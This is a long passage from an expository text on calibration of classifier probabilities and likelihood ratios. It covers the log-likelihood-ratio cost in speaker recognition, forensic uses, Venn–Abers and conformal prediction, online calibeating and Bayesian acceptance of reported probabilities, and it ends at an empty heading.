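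The test that flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives is calibrated if it reports a likelihood ratio of 4 for flagged cases and 1/4 for the rest. A flag is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely for a positive as for a negative, and the absence of a flag is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 as likely. Reporting 100 and 1/100 would be badly overconfident.

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any given base rate, this condition is equivalent to ordinary calibration of the resulting probabilities. The condition itself contains no base rate, so a calibrated ratio, unlike a calibrated probability, stays calibrated when the base rate changes, provided that the distributions within the classes don't change.

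The condition also limits how often the evidence can be strongly misleading. Multiplying it out and adding over all reports shows that the average ratio among negatives must be exactly 1. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) derives this among other consequences of the condition. In the example, the average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. At most one negative in 100 can therefore get a ratio of 100 or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 1.

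Van Leeuwen and Brümmer explain that the ratios always satisfy the condition if its probabilities come from the same model that produced the ratios. A real test needs labelled cases that were not used to build the model.

### If the log ratios are normal

If the reported likelihood ratios are calibrated, their distribution in one class determines their distribution in the other. Let x be the logarithm of the reported ratio, with density f₁ among positives and f₀ among negatives. Calibration requires f₀(x) = e^(−x) f₁(x).

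Suppose x is normally distributed among positives, with mean m and variance v. Apart from a constant factor, f₁(x) is then exp(−(x − m)²/(2v)), so the exponent of f₀ is

−x − (x − m)²/(2v) = −(x − (m − v))²/(2v) + v/2 − m

The first term on the right describes a normal distribution with mean m − v and the same variance v. The rest multiplies the density by exp(v/2 − m). This factor must be 1 because the total area under a density is 1, so v = 2m. The log ratios therefore have variance 2m in both classes, with mean m among positives and m − 2m = −m among negatives.

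The number m thus determines everything about such a classifier, including how well it separates the classes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent, which by symmetry is x = 0. If m = 2, the standard deviation is also 2, so the threshold is one standard deviation below the mean for positives. About 16% of positives fall below it, so the equal error rate is about 16%. A classifier with normal log ratios, a mean of 2 for positives and an equal error rate of 5% therefore can't be calibrated.

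Morrison (2024), in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, notes that Good credited the discovery to Turing. Radar engineers used the result in the 1950s. The result implies that the weight of evidence varies a lot from case to case. With m = 2, a typical positive gets a ratio of 7.4, but the middle two thirds of positives get ratios from 1 to 55, and 16% get a ratio below 1, which favours the wrong class. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) discusses Turing's model and advises checking the variance of the evidence before making important decisions.

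The constraint also gives a quick way to calibrate scores. In Morrison's example, the raw scores are normal with a variance of 1 and a mean of 6 for positives and 3 for negatives. The log ratio must then be 3 × score − 13.5, which has means of 4.5 and −4.5 and a variance of 9, as required. A score of 5 gives a log ratio of 1.5, which is a likelihood ratio of about 4.5.

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer tried this approach on a speaker recognition system under 25 conditions, with recordings of different lengths, and it worked as well as Platt scaling. They still advise against using it in general, because it is likely to fail if the scores aren't close to normal. Morrison's method transforms the scores so that their overall distribution matches the one a calibrated normal system would produce. In his tests it calibrated better than a straight-line fit. However, calibrated ratios don't have to be normal.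 The test that gives only 4 and 1/4 is perfectly calibrated, and no smooth curve could make its two values normal.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

To score reported ratios, Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-Independent Evaluation of Speaker Detection*, proposed the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/R) over positives + average of log₂(1 + R) over negatives]

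Cllr is the log score in another form. With a base rate of one half, a ratio of R gives a probability of R/(1 + R), and log₂(1 + 1/R) is the log penalty for that probability, measured in bits. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 gets a penalty of log₂ 2 = 1 in every case, so its Cllr is 1. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0. A value above 1 means that, by this measure, users would do better to ignore the system.

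Such values can occur even if a system separates the classes quite well. When the test reports likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4, its Cllr is 0.8 × log₂ 1.25 + 0.2 × log₂ 5 = 0.72. If it reports 100 and 1/100 instead, its Cllr rises to 1.34, although it flags the same cases.

Brümmer and du Preez split Cllr into a discrimination part and a calibration part. The discrimination part is the Cllr that remains after the best order-preserving correction of the ratios, which isotonic regression finds from the test labels. The calibration part is the rest. For the overconfident test, the two parts are 0.72 and 0.62, respectively.

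The discrimination part is a loss, despite its name. It corresponds to refinement in the earlier decomposition, with a base rate of one half. The discrimination term is 1 bit minus this part, which gives 0.28 bits for the test.

For calibrated systems with normal log ratios, the calibration part is zero and Cllr depends only on m. Morrison gives these values of Cllr:

| Mean m | Standard deviation | Middle ratio among positives | Equal error rate | Cllr |
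|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 31% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 16% | 0.52 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 90 | 7% | 0.24 |
| 8 | 4 | about 3,000 | 2% | 0.09 |

### Which base rates Cllr weights

Cllr averages over positives and negatives separately, so the share of positives in the test data doesn't affect it. People often call it application-independent for this reason, although it still gives some base rates more weight than others.

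To see how, consider someone who acts on a reported ratio. The best policy is to act when

ln R ≥ ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) − ln(π / (1 − π))

The base rate and the error costs affect the threshold only in combination. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011) expresses this combination as an effective base rate, the base rate that would give the same threshold if both errors were equally bad. For example, if the base rate is 1% and misses are ten times as bad as false alarms, the effective base rate is 9.2%.

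Cllr adds up the error rate over all effective base rates, with equal weight for equal steps in log odds, and rescales the total so that an uninformative system gets 1. But there is little error to add at extreme base rates. If one case in 1,000 is positive, even a system that always answers "negative" is wrong only 0.1% of the time. For the uninformative system, effective base rates between 10% and 90% account for 85% of the total, while those below 1% or above 99% account for less than 1.5%. Cllr is therefore a poor measure of how well a system can find one voice among thousands.

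*Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) shows that averaging over base rates as well doesn't avoid the choice of how to weight thresholds, since it only produces another set of weights. The paper compared several scoring rules for fitting a straight line from speaker recognition scores to log likelihood ratios, with the goal of doing well at likelihood-ratio thresholds of about 100 and 1,000. Rules that gave more weight to high thresholds worked better than the log score, because no straight line could calibrate the system well everywhere.

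Plotting the error rate against the effective base rate avoids fixing the weights in advance. Brümmer and de Villiers compare this curve with the error rate from using the base rate alone. Wherever a system's curve is higher, its likelihood ratios are badly calibrated for that effective base rate, and it would be better to ignore them and use the base rate alone.

### Speaker recognition adopts the format

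A speaker recognition system compares two recordings and scores how likely it is that the same person is speaking in both. The same system might help a bank verify customers, help the police search intercepted calls, or provide evidence in court. The base rates and the consequences of errors differ widely between these uses, so a fixed decision threshold can't suit them all.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public evaluations of such systems since 1996. For many years, participants had to submit a score and a yes-or-no decision for each comparison. According to Brümmer and de Villiers, the official measure used an effective base rate of about 9.2% until 2008 and 0.1% in 2010. Participants didn't know at first how to calibrate their systems for the lower rate, and NIST had underestimated how many comparisons it needed. As a rule of thumb, one needs at least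 30 errors of each kind to estimate the error rates. If a system raises a false alarm in one of 10,000 comparisons between different speakers, getting 30 false alarms takes about 300,000 such comparisons.

In 2012, NIST required every score to be the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio and stopped asking for decisions. NIST's *SRE12 Results* explains that, with scores in this form, NIST could derive the threshold from the costs and the base rate and apply it itself. The main measure averaged the cost at two settings, partly to reward good calibration over a wider range, so a participant could no longer do well by tuning one threshold.

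### Likelihood ratios in forensic science

In court, an expert can report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury, although some Bayesians dispute that anyone should simply adopt another person's ratio. In *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods*, Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi (2026) report that forensic scientists use these ratios across Europe and in Australia and New Zealand, while those in the United States use them mainly for DNA.

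In *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*, McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025) computed likelihood ratios from the activity records that iPhones store. Volunteers carried four iPhones at once while they performed 19 activities, such as walking, driving and punching. For each pair of activities, the researchers trained a classifier on one-minute stretches of data, calibrated its scores with Platt scaling, and divided the resulting odds by the odds in the training data. A finding might then be that the records are fifty times more likely if the user was driving than if they were sitting at home.

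The average Cllr over the 171 pairs was 0.50 for people who were not in the training data, and 167 pairs had a Cllr below 1. The system failed to tell punching from kicking, punching from dragging a heavy object, a lift going up from one going down, or trains from trams. For trains and trams, the Cllr was 1.02, of which 0.94 was the discrimination part and 0.08 the calibration part. A discrimination part of 0.94 means that the records contained only 0.06 bits of usable information, which is less than the calibration loss, although McCarthy and colleagues call the calibration for this pair close to optimal.

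The most accurate classifier, a random forest, classified 86.6% of cases correctly, compared with 85.0% for the chosen method, CatBoost, but it produced worse likelihood ratios, with an average Cllr of 0.61. When McCarthy and colleagues tested the system on an iPhone model that was missing from the training data, Cllr rose by 0.04 on average and by 0.19 for one pair. A change in the base rate could not have caused this, since Cllr averages over each class separately. The scores within the classes must have changed, but the adjustment for base rates assumes that they stay the same.

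Forensic systems can reach much lower Cllr values. In *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, Vergeer (2026) compared glass fragments by chemical composition and reached an average Cllr of 0.034. An earlier system of the same type had a Cllr of 0.15 on similar data, and 70% of that was calibration error. A system that recalibrates its ratios afterwards did better than both, with 0.022.

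Vergeer nevertheless wants to avoid recalibration because of what the ratio means. His system compares how probable the composition of the crime-scene glass is if it came from the suspect's window with how probable it is for glass in general. A match between rare types of glass therefore counts for more than an equally close match between common ones. A system that uses only the difference between two fragments gives both matches the same score, so its ratios can be calibrated but still have grouping loss.

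A likelihood ratio doesn't include a base rate, but it can still depend on other priors. Suppose a man's DNA profile from a crime scene matches the suspect's and doesn't occur in a database of 1,000 men. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the profile's frequency, which is unknown. Cereda and colleagues compare nine ways to estimate it. Adding the crime-scene profile to the database and counting gives a ratio of 1,001. A Bayesian version with a flat prior on the frequency gives about 500. A third method uses the share of profiles that occur only once, and gives about 10,000 if 900 of the 1,000 do. None of these figures includes a base rate for guilt, but they differ by a factor of up to 20 because the methods make different assumptions about unseen profiles.

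### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a likelihood ratio for one class against all the others depends on the base rates of those other classes. Suppose a phone record is 8 times as probable if the owner was walking as if they were on a train, and twice as probable if they were on a tram as if they were on a train. The ratio for walking against not walking is 6 if trains are twice as common as trams, and 4.8 if trams are twice as common as trains. The ratio changes, even though the evidence is the same, because "not walking" covers a different mix of train and tram journeys.

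The solution is to report a number for every class, here 8 for walking, 2 for the tram and 1 for the train. Only the proportions matter, so 80, 20 and 10 would mean the same. A user with prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 multiplies each by the number for its class, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

Noé and colleagues turn this multiplication back into addition. Three classes have two independent log ratios, which define an arrow on a flat map whose centre stands for equal probabilities. The prior is one arrow from the centre, the evidence is another, and adding them gives the final probabilities. Evidence that favours no class is an arrow of length zero. With two classes the map is a line, and the evidence arrow is the ordinary weight of evidence. Each additional class adds a dimension. The map treats all the classes alike and comes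 from a geometry that the statistician John Aitchison developed for data about proportions.

Calibration carries over directly to more than two classes. If a calibrated system reports 8, 2 and 1 for walking, tram and train, that report must be 8 times as common when people are walking as when they are on a train, and twice as common on a tram as on a train. Noé and colleagues also extend the normal-distribution result. If a calibrated system's evidence arrows are normally distributed in one class, they are normally distributed in every class with the same spread, and this spread determines each class's average. Their work is mainly conceptual, but they also use it to build a classifier whose outputs are meant to be calibrated evidence of this kind.

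Evidence for distinguishing many classes can be weak in practice. McCarthy and colleagues evaluated all 19 activities at once using a multiclass version of Cllr, rescaled so that an uninformative system scores 1, and got 0.96. The score improved to 0.78 after they merged the activities into five groups, such as transport and movement on foot or by bicycle.

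## Calibration guarantees without a prior

Most methods for turning scores into probabilities make assumptions about the data, such as the S-shaped curve of Platt scaling or the prior of a Bayesian model. Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed methods that guarantee a form of calibration while assuming only exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases, past and new, carries no information. This is slightly weaker than assuming that the cases come independently from the same source. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because dealing an ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace.

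Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov point out in *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting* that the guarantee can't apply to a single reported probability. Suppose the cases have no features and a forecaster has seen ten of them, three of which were positive. These data could come from a population with a base rate of 30% or 40%. The next case has a 30% chance of being positive in the first population and a 40% chance in the second, so no single number the forecaster reports can be right for both.

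### Venn prediction

Vovk and colleagues therefore report two probabilities for each new case. Their method, Venn prediction, takes its name from John Venn and works as follows:

1. Give the new case the label 0 and add it to the past cases.
2. Sort all the cases into groups, using any rule that ignores their order.
3. Record the share of positives in the new case's group as p₀.
4. Start again with the label 1, and record the share as p₁.

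Suppose a clinic groups its patients by whether they smoke. Three of the nine smokers among its past patients had a disease, and the new patient smokes. If her label is 0, her group has three positives among ten patients, so p₀ is 0.3. If her label is 1, the group has four, so p₁ is 0.4.

Vovk and Petej (2012) prove in *Venn–Abers Predictors* that whichever of the two numbers matches the true label is perfectly calibrated. This number, P, is p₁ if the case turns out to be positive and p₀ if negative. Among all cases where P equals s, a share s is positive.

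A small example shows why. Take five cases without features, two of them positive, and put them all in one group. Under exchangeability, each of the five is equally likely to be the new one:

| New case | Chance | Positives among the four past cases | p₀ | p₁ | Number for the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Negative | 3/5 | 2 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |

The number for the true label is 2/5 in both rows, and the new case is positive 2/5 of the time. The same argument works for any grouping. Once the new case has its true label, it is equally likely to be any member of its group, so its chance of being positive is the group's share of positives.

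Identifying the calibrated number requires knowing the label, so the guarantee is useful only when the two numbers are close. A rule that puts every case in its own group always gives 0 and 1, which meets the guarantee but tells the user nothing. The guarantee is an average over both possible past data and new cases, so it doesn't ensure calibration for one fixed set of past cases.

The two numbers are closer in large groups, but a large group may include very different patients. If the clinic compares the new patient only with smokers over 60, and two of the three in its records had the disease, the pair becomes 0.5 and 0.75. This is the reference class problem again, although here the gap between the numbers at least shows the user that the group is small.

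Vovk and colleagues tested the method on 9,298 handwritten digits, which they put into ten groups according to the label of each image's nearest neighbour. The program made errors on 4.25% of the digits, and its intervals for the probability of error ran on average from 4.07% to 4.19%. The discrepancy is well within chance. This comparison checks only the average, so it supports only calibration-in-the-large. Vovk and colleagues also prove that some grouping rules bring both ends of the interval arbitrarily close to the true probability given the features as data accumulate, whatever the distribution, but the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

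### Venn–Abers prediction and the cost of merging

Venn–Abers prediction, which did well in the comparison on 21 classifiers, is Venn prediction that groups together cases with the same isotonic regression estimate.

The two numbers can be far apart, as the eight scored cases that illustrated isotonic regression show. Their labels, in order of score, were 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and a new case with a score of 0.5 falls in the middle. With the label 0, it joins the three cases just below it, one of which is positive, so p₀ is 1/4. With the label 1, it joins the two cases just above it, one of which is positive, so p₁ is 2/3. Eight cases are too few to estimate the probability at this score precisely.

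The full method is slow because it retrains the classifier for both possible labels of every new case. A simplified version trains the classifier only once, but it loses the guarantee if the isotonic regression uses the same cases. Vovk and Petej show this with a classifier that gives every case it hasn't seen the highest score. The pair of probabilities for a new case is then about 2/3 and 1, even though half of all cases are positive. Training the classifier on separate cases avoids this problem because the remaining cases and the new one are still exchangeable.

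Most users want one number. The usual formula, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), makes the extra log penalty from using the merged number the same for both labels. For the smoker it gives 0.4/1.1, or 4/11. In general, if k of the n past cases in a group are positive and the grouping ignores labels, the pair is k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1), and the formula turns it into

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is exactly the estimate that a Bayesian gets from a flat prior, so merging the pair brings back a prior that the method had avoided. The Brier score formula gives 0.365 for the smoker instead of 0.364, so the result also depends on the scoring rule.

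Merging also hides how much data there was. The pairs (0.49, 0.51) and (0.1, 0.9) both become 0.5, although the first rests on many cases and the second on almost none. The merged number also has no calibration guarantee. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn in general that such guarantees often apply to the whole set or interval. Vovk and Petej merged their pairs only to compare methods, and they don't recommend it for other purposes. Across their six classifiers and nine data sets, plain isotonic regression had an infinite log loss every time. The merged Venn–Abers number always had a finite log loss because it can never be 0 or 1.

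### Conformal prediction guarantees something else

Conformal prediction also tries each label for the new case, but it reports a set of labels. It gives every case a strangeness value, such as its distance from the nearest case with the same label. With 19 past cases and a new one, a user who wants 90% confidence drops a label if it makes the new case one of the two strangest of the twenty. Conformal prediction also needs only exchangeability (Vovk, 2025). Under that assumption, the true label puts the new case among the two strangest at most 10% of the time, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

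This property is called coverage, and it is different from calibration. Suppose half of all cases are positive and the features are useless. A method can reach 90% coverage by reporting both labels for 80% of cases and guessing a single label for the rest, because the sets with both labels always contain the true label and half of the guesses are right. But when the method reports a single label, that label has only a 50% chance of being correct, even though the method's confidence level is 90%.

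### The limit for scores on a continuous scale

Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration all map different scores to different probabilities. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that no such method can guarantee, for every distribution, that its calibration error shrinks to zero as the number of labelled cases grows.

Scores on a continuous scale never repeat, so a sample has at most one label for each score. In one population, every case could have a 50% chance of being positive, whatever its score. In another, the score could determine the label, but with the label switching between positive and negative over such small changes in score that no data set of realistic size could distinguish this population from the first.

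Suppose a method gives 90% confidence intervals for the share of positives at each score, valid for every population. In the second population this share is 0 or 1, so the interval must contain the case's own label at least 90% of the time. The same must hold in the first population, because the data look the same, but there the interval must also contain 0.5 at least 90% of the time. Both conditions hold together at least 80% of the time, and the interval is then at least 0.5 wide, so the average width is at least 0.4, even with unlimited data. A calibrated probability with a known margin of error would supply such an interval, so that margin can't shrink to zero either.

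Binning avoids this limit because many cases share each reported value. The share of positives in a bin is a proportion, which one can estimate without knowing anything about the distribution. For ten fixed bins with 1,000 labelled cases each, Gupta and colleagues' bound puts all ten observed shares within about 0.07 of the true ones, with 90% confidence. However, binning often increases the grouping loss.

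The second population is bizarre, and assuming that the share of positives changes smoothly with the score rules it out, so the theorem doesn't show that Platt scaling works badly. But the guarantee then depends on this assumption about the distribution, and fails if the assumption is wrong.

### When the Bayesian's prior is wrong

Melluish, Saunders and colleagues (2001) tested how much a wrong prior matters in *Comparing the Bayes and typicalness frameworks*. They compared Bayesian methods with an early form of conformal prediction, first on predicting a number. Each case had five inputs, drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, and the output was a weighted sum of the inputs plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. They generated ten data sets, each with 100 training and 100 test cases, and drew new weights for each set from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

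The Bayesian method used the correct formula and noise level. Its prior for the weights was normal with mean 0 and variance 1/a, which was exactly right when a = 1. With that prior, its intervals contained at least the promised share of outputs. With a = 10,000, the prior put the weights at typically about 0.01 in size, and the 90% intervals contained only about 15% of the outputs.

The intervals were almost equally wide in both cases. A rough calculation shows that, with 100 training cases, the wrong prior shrinks the estimated weights to about a quarter of their true values. The typical error is then about 10, but the 90% interval still reaches only about 1.7 to either side of the prediction, because the method treats the noise level as known. The prior-free method started from the same kind of prediction but estimated its accuracy from the actual errors. Its intervals contained almost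 exactly the stated share of outcomes for every value of a, and they widened as the predictions got worse.

The Bayesian intervals were too narrow on real data on car fuel consumption. On Boston house prices they were valid but much wider than the prior-free ones. In the two-class tests, both approaches were valid when the prior was right. When Melluish and colleagues added noise and changed how the classifier measured similarity, the Bayesian method made too many errors at many confidence levels, as it did on heart disease data. The prior-free method stayed valid in both tests.

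The experiment shows that a Bayesian's stated confidence can be badly wrong even when only the prior is wrong. But the failure at 15% comes from an extreme prior, off by a factor of 100, and from a Bayesian who never questions the noise level. Anyone who looked at the large errors on the training data would have seen that something was wrong, and a Bayesian who was unsure about the noise would have widened the intervals. The two-class test also changed more than the prior, so it can't isolate the prior's effect.

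A Bayesian with the right prior also has the advantage that her 90% applies to the particular training data and inputs she has seen, while the prior-free 90% is an average over data sets and cases. In *The typicalness framework* (2001), a longer version of the paper, Melluish and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods are optimal with the right prior, but reply that common priors are often wrong for real data.

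### Calibration on any sequence

Exchangeability fails if the weather changes over the years, and it fails completely if an opponent chooses the outcomes. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can be calibrated even then. The forecaster needs no knowledge of the events but has to randomize.

If a forecaster reports single probabilities without randomizing, an opponent who knows the method can always make the forecasts miscalibrated. The opponent works out each forecast in advance and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The observed frequency of rain is then 1 after forecasts below 0.5 and 0 after all others, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5.

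Randomizing helps because the opponent may know the method and the whole history but not the result of today's draw. One simple procedure, which Foster and Hart call forecast hedging, picks at random between two neighbouring forecasts whose past errors have opposite signs. Suppose the forecaster uses only tenths. So far, it has rained on three more of the days forecast at 0.4 than the forecasts implied, and on one fewer of the days forecast at 0.5. The forecaster says 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4, so the expected past error of the chosen forecast is 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0.

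The sum of the squared errors for these two forecasts is 3² + 1² = 10. Whether or not it rains, this sum rises by only about 0.4 on average. If the forecaster had always said 0.4 here, the opponent could have made it rain and raised the sum by almost 4. A suitable pair of neighbours, or a forecast with no past error, always exists because forecasts of 0 can only be too low and forecasts of 1 can only be too high. Over many days, the errors per day shrink to about the spacing between the allowed forecasts, so a fine enough grid makes them as small as one likes.

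The forecaster can also avoid this problem without randomizing. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, let the forecaster report a narrow interval, giving two numbers instead of one, much as Venn prediction does. Foster and Hart instead relax the test by letting nearby forecasts count partly towards the same bin. A deterministic forecaster could then pass the test against the opponent above by alternating between 0.499 and 0.5, because it would rain on half the days and the test would treat the two forecasts as nearly the same.

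### Does calibration show any knowledge?

If a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the calibration test, passing it is not evidence of knowledge. Even a forecaster who always gives the same probability has to know the base rate to pass.

Foster and Hart, who think expertise lies in refinement, accept the objection and would test experts with the Brier score. If it rains on every odd day and never on an even day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated in the long run and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is also calibrated but has a score of 0. The difference in their scores comes entirely from refinement. No procedure can guarantee a low Brier score on every sequence, because if rain is as unpredictable as a fair coin, nobody can do better than 0.25 in the long run.

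A forecaster who switched to a know-nothing procedure would become calibrated but lose any expertise. Foster and Hart's method, calibeating, avoids this by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days that had the same forecast. Suppose an expert in the alternating weather says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. This expert sorts the days perfectly but has a Brier score of 0.0625, all of it from miscalibration. Once each forecast has occurred once, calibeating replaces 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%, and makes no further errors.

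On any sequence, even one that an opponent chooses, the new Brier score is at most the expert's refinement plus a small penalty for learning. Summed over days, the penalty for each value the expert uses is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, with one term for each day the expert uses that value. With eleven values and 10,000 days, this adds at most 0.009 to the average score.

An ignorant forecaster who reports a new number every day has a refinement of zero, because every group contains a single day. Calibeating these forecasts doesn't produce a low Brier score, since each new number adds the full error of learning a new group's average. Measured refinement is therefore evidence of knowledge only if the forecaster uses few values compared with the number of days. The Brier score of the original forecasts doesn't improve just because the forecaster reports a new number every day.

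*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025, revised 2026) shows that calibration does not depend on using the Brier score, because if the miscalibration term approaches zero under that score, it does so under every bounded proper rule. Calibeating, however, can depend on the rule. In one example, an expert forecasts 0.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the others, while a rival forecasts 0.5 on 60% of days and is certain and right on the rest. Both are calibrated, and the rival has the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.16) but a very slightly worse spherical score (−0.8243 against −0.8246). The rival therefore calibeats the expert under the Brier score but not under the spherical score.

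The simple method of using past frequencies still works for every proper rule whose penalties change smoothly with the report. For bounded rules with jumps, such as accuracy, Foster and Hart use a randomized procedure that groups days by both the expert's forecast and its own forecast. These results exclude the log score because its penalties are unbounded. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) gives a more general method that runs a separate learning algorithm for each value the expert uses. If the algorithm does almost as well as the best fixed forecast in hindsight under a given proper rule, the combination calibeats the expert under that rule. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) describes a single algorithm that works for both the log and the squared loss.

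Calibrated forecasts have some value to users even when the forecaster has no knowledge. Foster and Hart prove that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run, whatever the gains and losses from their actions. This means they could not have done noticeably better by switching to a different action every time they heard a particular forecast. But in the alternating weather, someone who hears 50% every day either always carries an umbrella or never does, while someone who listens to the better forecaster carries one only when it rains.

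### When the population changes

Online procedures like these need each outcome before making the next forecast. A deployed classifier often gets no new labels, so it keeps a correction fitted to an earlier population. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites evidence that calibration gets worse when the data change, even where accuracy is partly preserved, although larger models with more training data tend to be less affected.

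*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested recalibration on images increasingly different from those used to fit it. Recalibration helped with mildly corrupted images, but the benefit fell sharply as the corruption increased, and under severe changes some models were worse calibrated than without it. This can happen when recalibration raises the confidence of an underconfident model. Suppose a model reports 0.8 when it is right 90% of the time, and recalibration changes the report to 0.9. If only 70% of such answers are right on blurred images, recalibration doubles the error on those images from 0.1 to 0.2.

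A classifier with grouping loss can lose its calibration when the mix of cases changes, even if the true probability for each combination of features stays the same. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. The earlier classifier reports 0.5 for two equally common types of case, whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the first type grows to 80% of the population, 74% of cases are positive, so the reported 0.5 is too low by 0.24. A classifier that reported 0.9 for the first type and 0.1 for the second would still be calibrated.

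Reweighting the old cases can correct for this. Each case of the first type counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each case of the second type 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times, which gives a weighted share of positives of 0.74, as required. Gupta and colleagues prove that binning with such weights keeps its distribution-free guarantee if the weights are known and lie between fixed limits. The margin of error grows with the square of the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible weight, here 4² = 16. If the weights are estimated from unlabelled cases, the guarantee holds only in the limit, and only if the estimates converge to the true weights.

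Weighting can't help with kinds of case that never occurred in the old data, and it gives wrong answers if the true probabilities have changed. A change in the base rate needs a different correction. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other models' answers, therefore tests these possibilities separately. It also cautions that the failure of one weighting method doesn't prove the true probabilities have changed.

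Detecting a change in those probabilities generally requires new labels. Even with new labels, calibeating adapts slowly because its guarantee covers the whole sequence and weights every past day equally. If it rained after 40% of the first 1,000 forecasts of a given value and the rate then jumps to 80%, calibeating will give only about 44% after 100 more such forecasts.

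## Whether a Bayesian should accept a classifier's probability

The guarantees for methods without a prior are averages over many cases. A Bayesian has to decide what to believe about one case after seeing one report, such as 0.9. A short argument concludes that she should believe 0.9 too:

1. The report is an observation, like the reading on a thermometer.
2. After an observation, a Bayesian's new probability for the class is her earlier probability of the class given that observation, here P(Y = 1 | Q = 0.9).
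3. She believes that the classifier is calibrated for cases like this one, so for her P(Y = 1 | Q = 0.9) = 0.9.
4. Once she has the report, nothing else she knows bears on the case.

Her new probability is therefore 0.9. It replaces her earlier one, since the report already includes a base rate.

None of the premises concerns how the classifier was built. A Bayesian can accept a probability from a support vector machine trained without a prior as readily as one from a Bayesian neural network, if she believes equally firmly that each is calibrated. The prior that matters is her own, about how the classifier's reported probabilities relate to the true classes. Knowing how the classifier was built can still affect her belief that it is calibrated. If half the training cases were positive but few of her own patients are ill, she should doubt that it is calibrated for them.

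### How far a track record goes

A user can't directly observe that a classifier is calibrated. She might know that 32 of 40 past cases scored 0.9 were positive, but to get a probability for the next such case, she also needs a prior for the share of positives among all of them. A uniform prior treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and gives (32 + 1)/(40 + 2) = 0.79. If she trusted the classifier from the start, she might use a Beta(9,1) prior, which counts as much as ten earlier cases, nine of them positive, and gives (32 + 9)/(40 + 10) = 0.82.

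She can't accept 0.9 under either prior, but she would get 0.896 if her earlier trust were worth 1,000 cases. That isn't absurd, since a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce a record this bad or worse about 4% of the time. If the record were 3,200 positives in 4,000 cases, the first two priors would both give 0.80, and even the strongest would give only 0.82.

A classifier with continuous outputs may never repeat a score, so a Bayesian needs a prior for the whole calibration curve. Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Don’t guess what’s true*, show how to do this with a "probability transducer", a function that turns a classifier's raw output into a probability. They treat the classifier like a medical test, whose results mean little until one knows how the test performed on people with known diagnoses.

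They train the classifier as usual and then run it on labelled cases it hasn't seen. Next, they model the joint distribution of class and output as a weighted sum of many simple distributions, with a prior that assumes little more than a smooth curve. The fit takes hours but is needed only once, and converting a new output to a probability then takes less than a second. The method also shows how much the curve might change with more data.

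They tested it on predicting which molecules act on a certain protein; 9% of them did. A random forest's output is the share of its decision trees that vote "active". An output of 0.3 corresponded to a probability of about 40%, 0.5 to about 75%, and 1 to about 92%. When they extended the curve for a neural network to outputs far from any in the calibration data, the probability returned to about 50%, with a wide margin of uncertainty, while the softmax function's probabilities approached 0 or 1. The caution is sensible, but the 50% presumably comes from the prior, since only 9% of the molecules were active.

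Dyrland and colleagues then chose the decision with the highest expected gain for each of 3,588 new molecules. In one scenario, where overlooking an active molecule was heavily penalized, the forest with the transducer overlooked 7 of the 326 active molecules, compared with about 80 without it, but wrongly kept 212 inactive ones instead of 37. In another scenario, keeping a molecule was worthwhile only if its probability of being active was above 95%. The transducer never gave a probability above 93%, so the best policy was to reject every molecule without running the classifier.

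These results overstate what the Bayesian calculation adds, because the standard method it was compared with always picked the class the classifier favoured and ignored the gains and losses. Platt scaling or isotonic regression, with the right threshold for each scenario, would be a fairer comparison and might have done nearly as well.

The transducer can also use the distribution of outputs within each class, which amounts to reporting likelihood ratios. Dyrland and colleagues changed the test set so that two thirds of the molecules were active and gave the transducer the new base rate. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible decisions) to 1 (the best), the forest's median score over many scenarios fell from 0.967 to 0.834 without the transducer, but only from 0.974 to 0.967 with it.

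### Other information about the case

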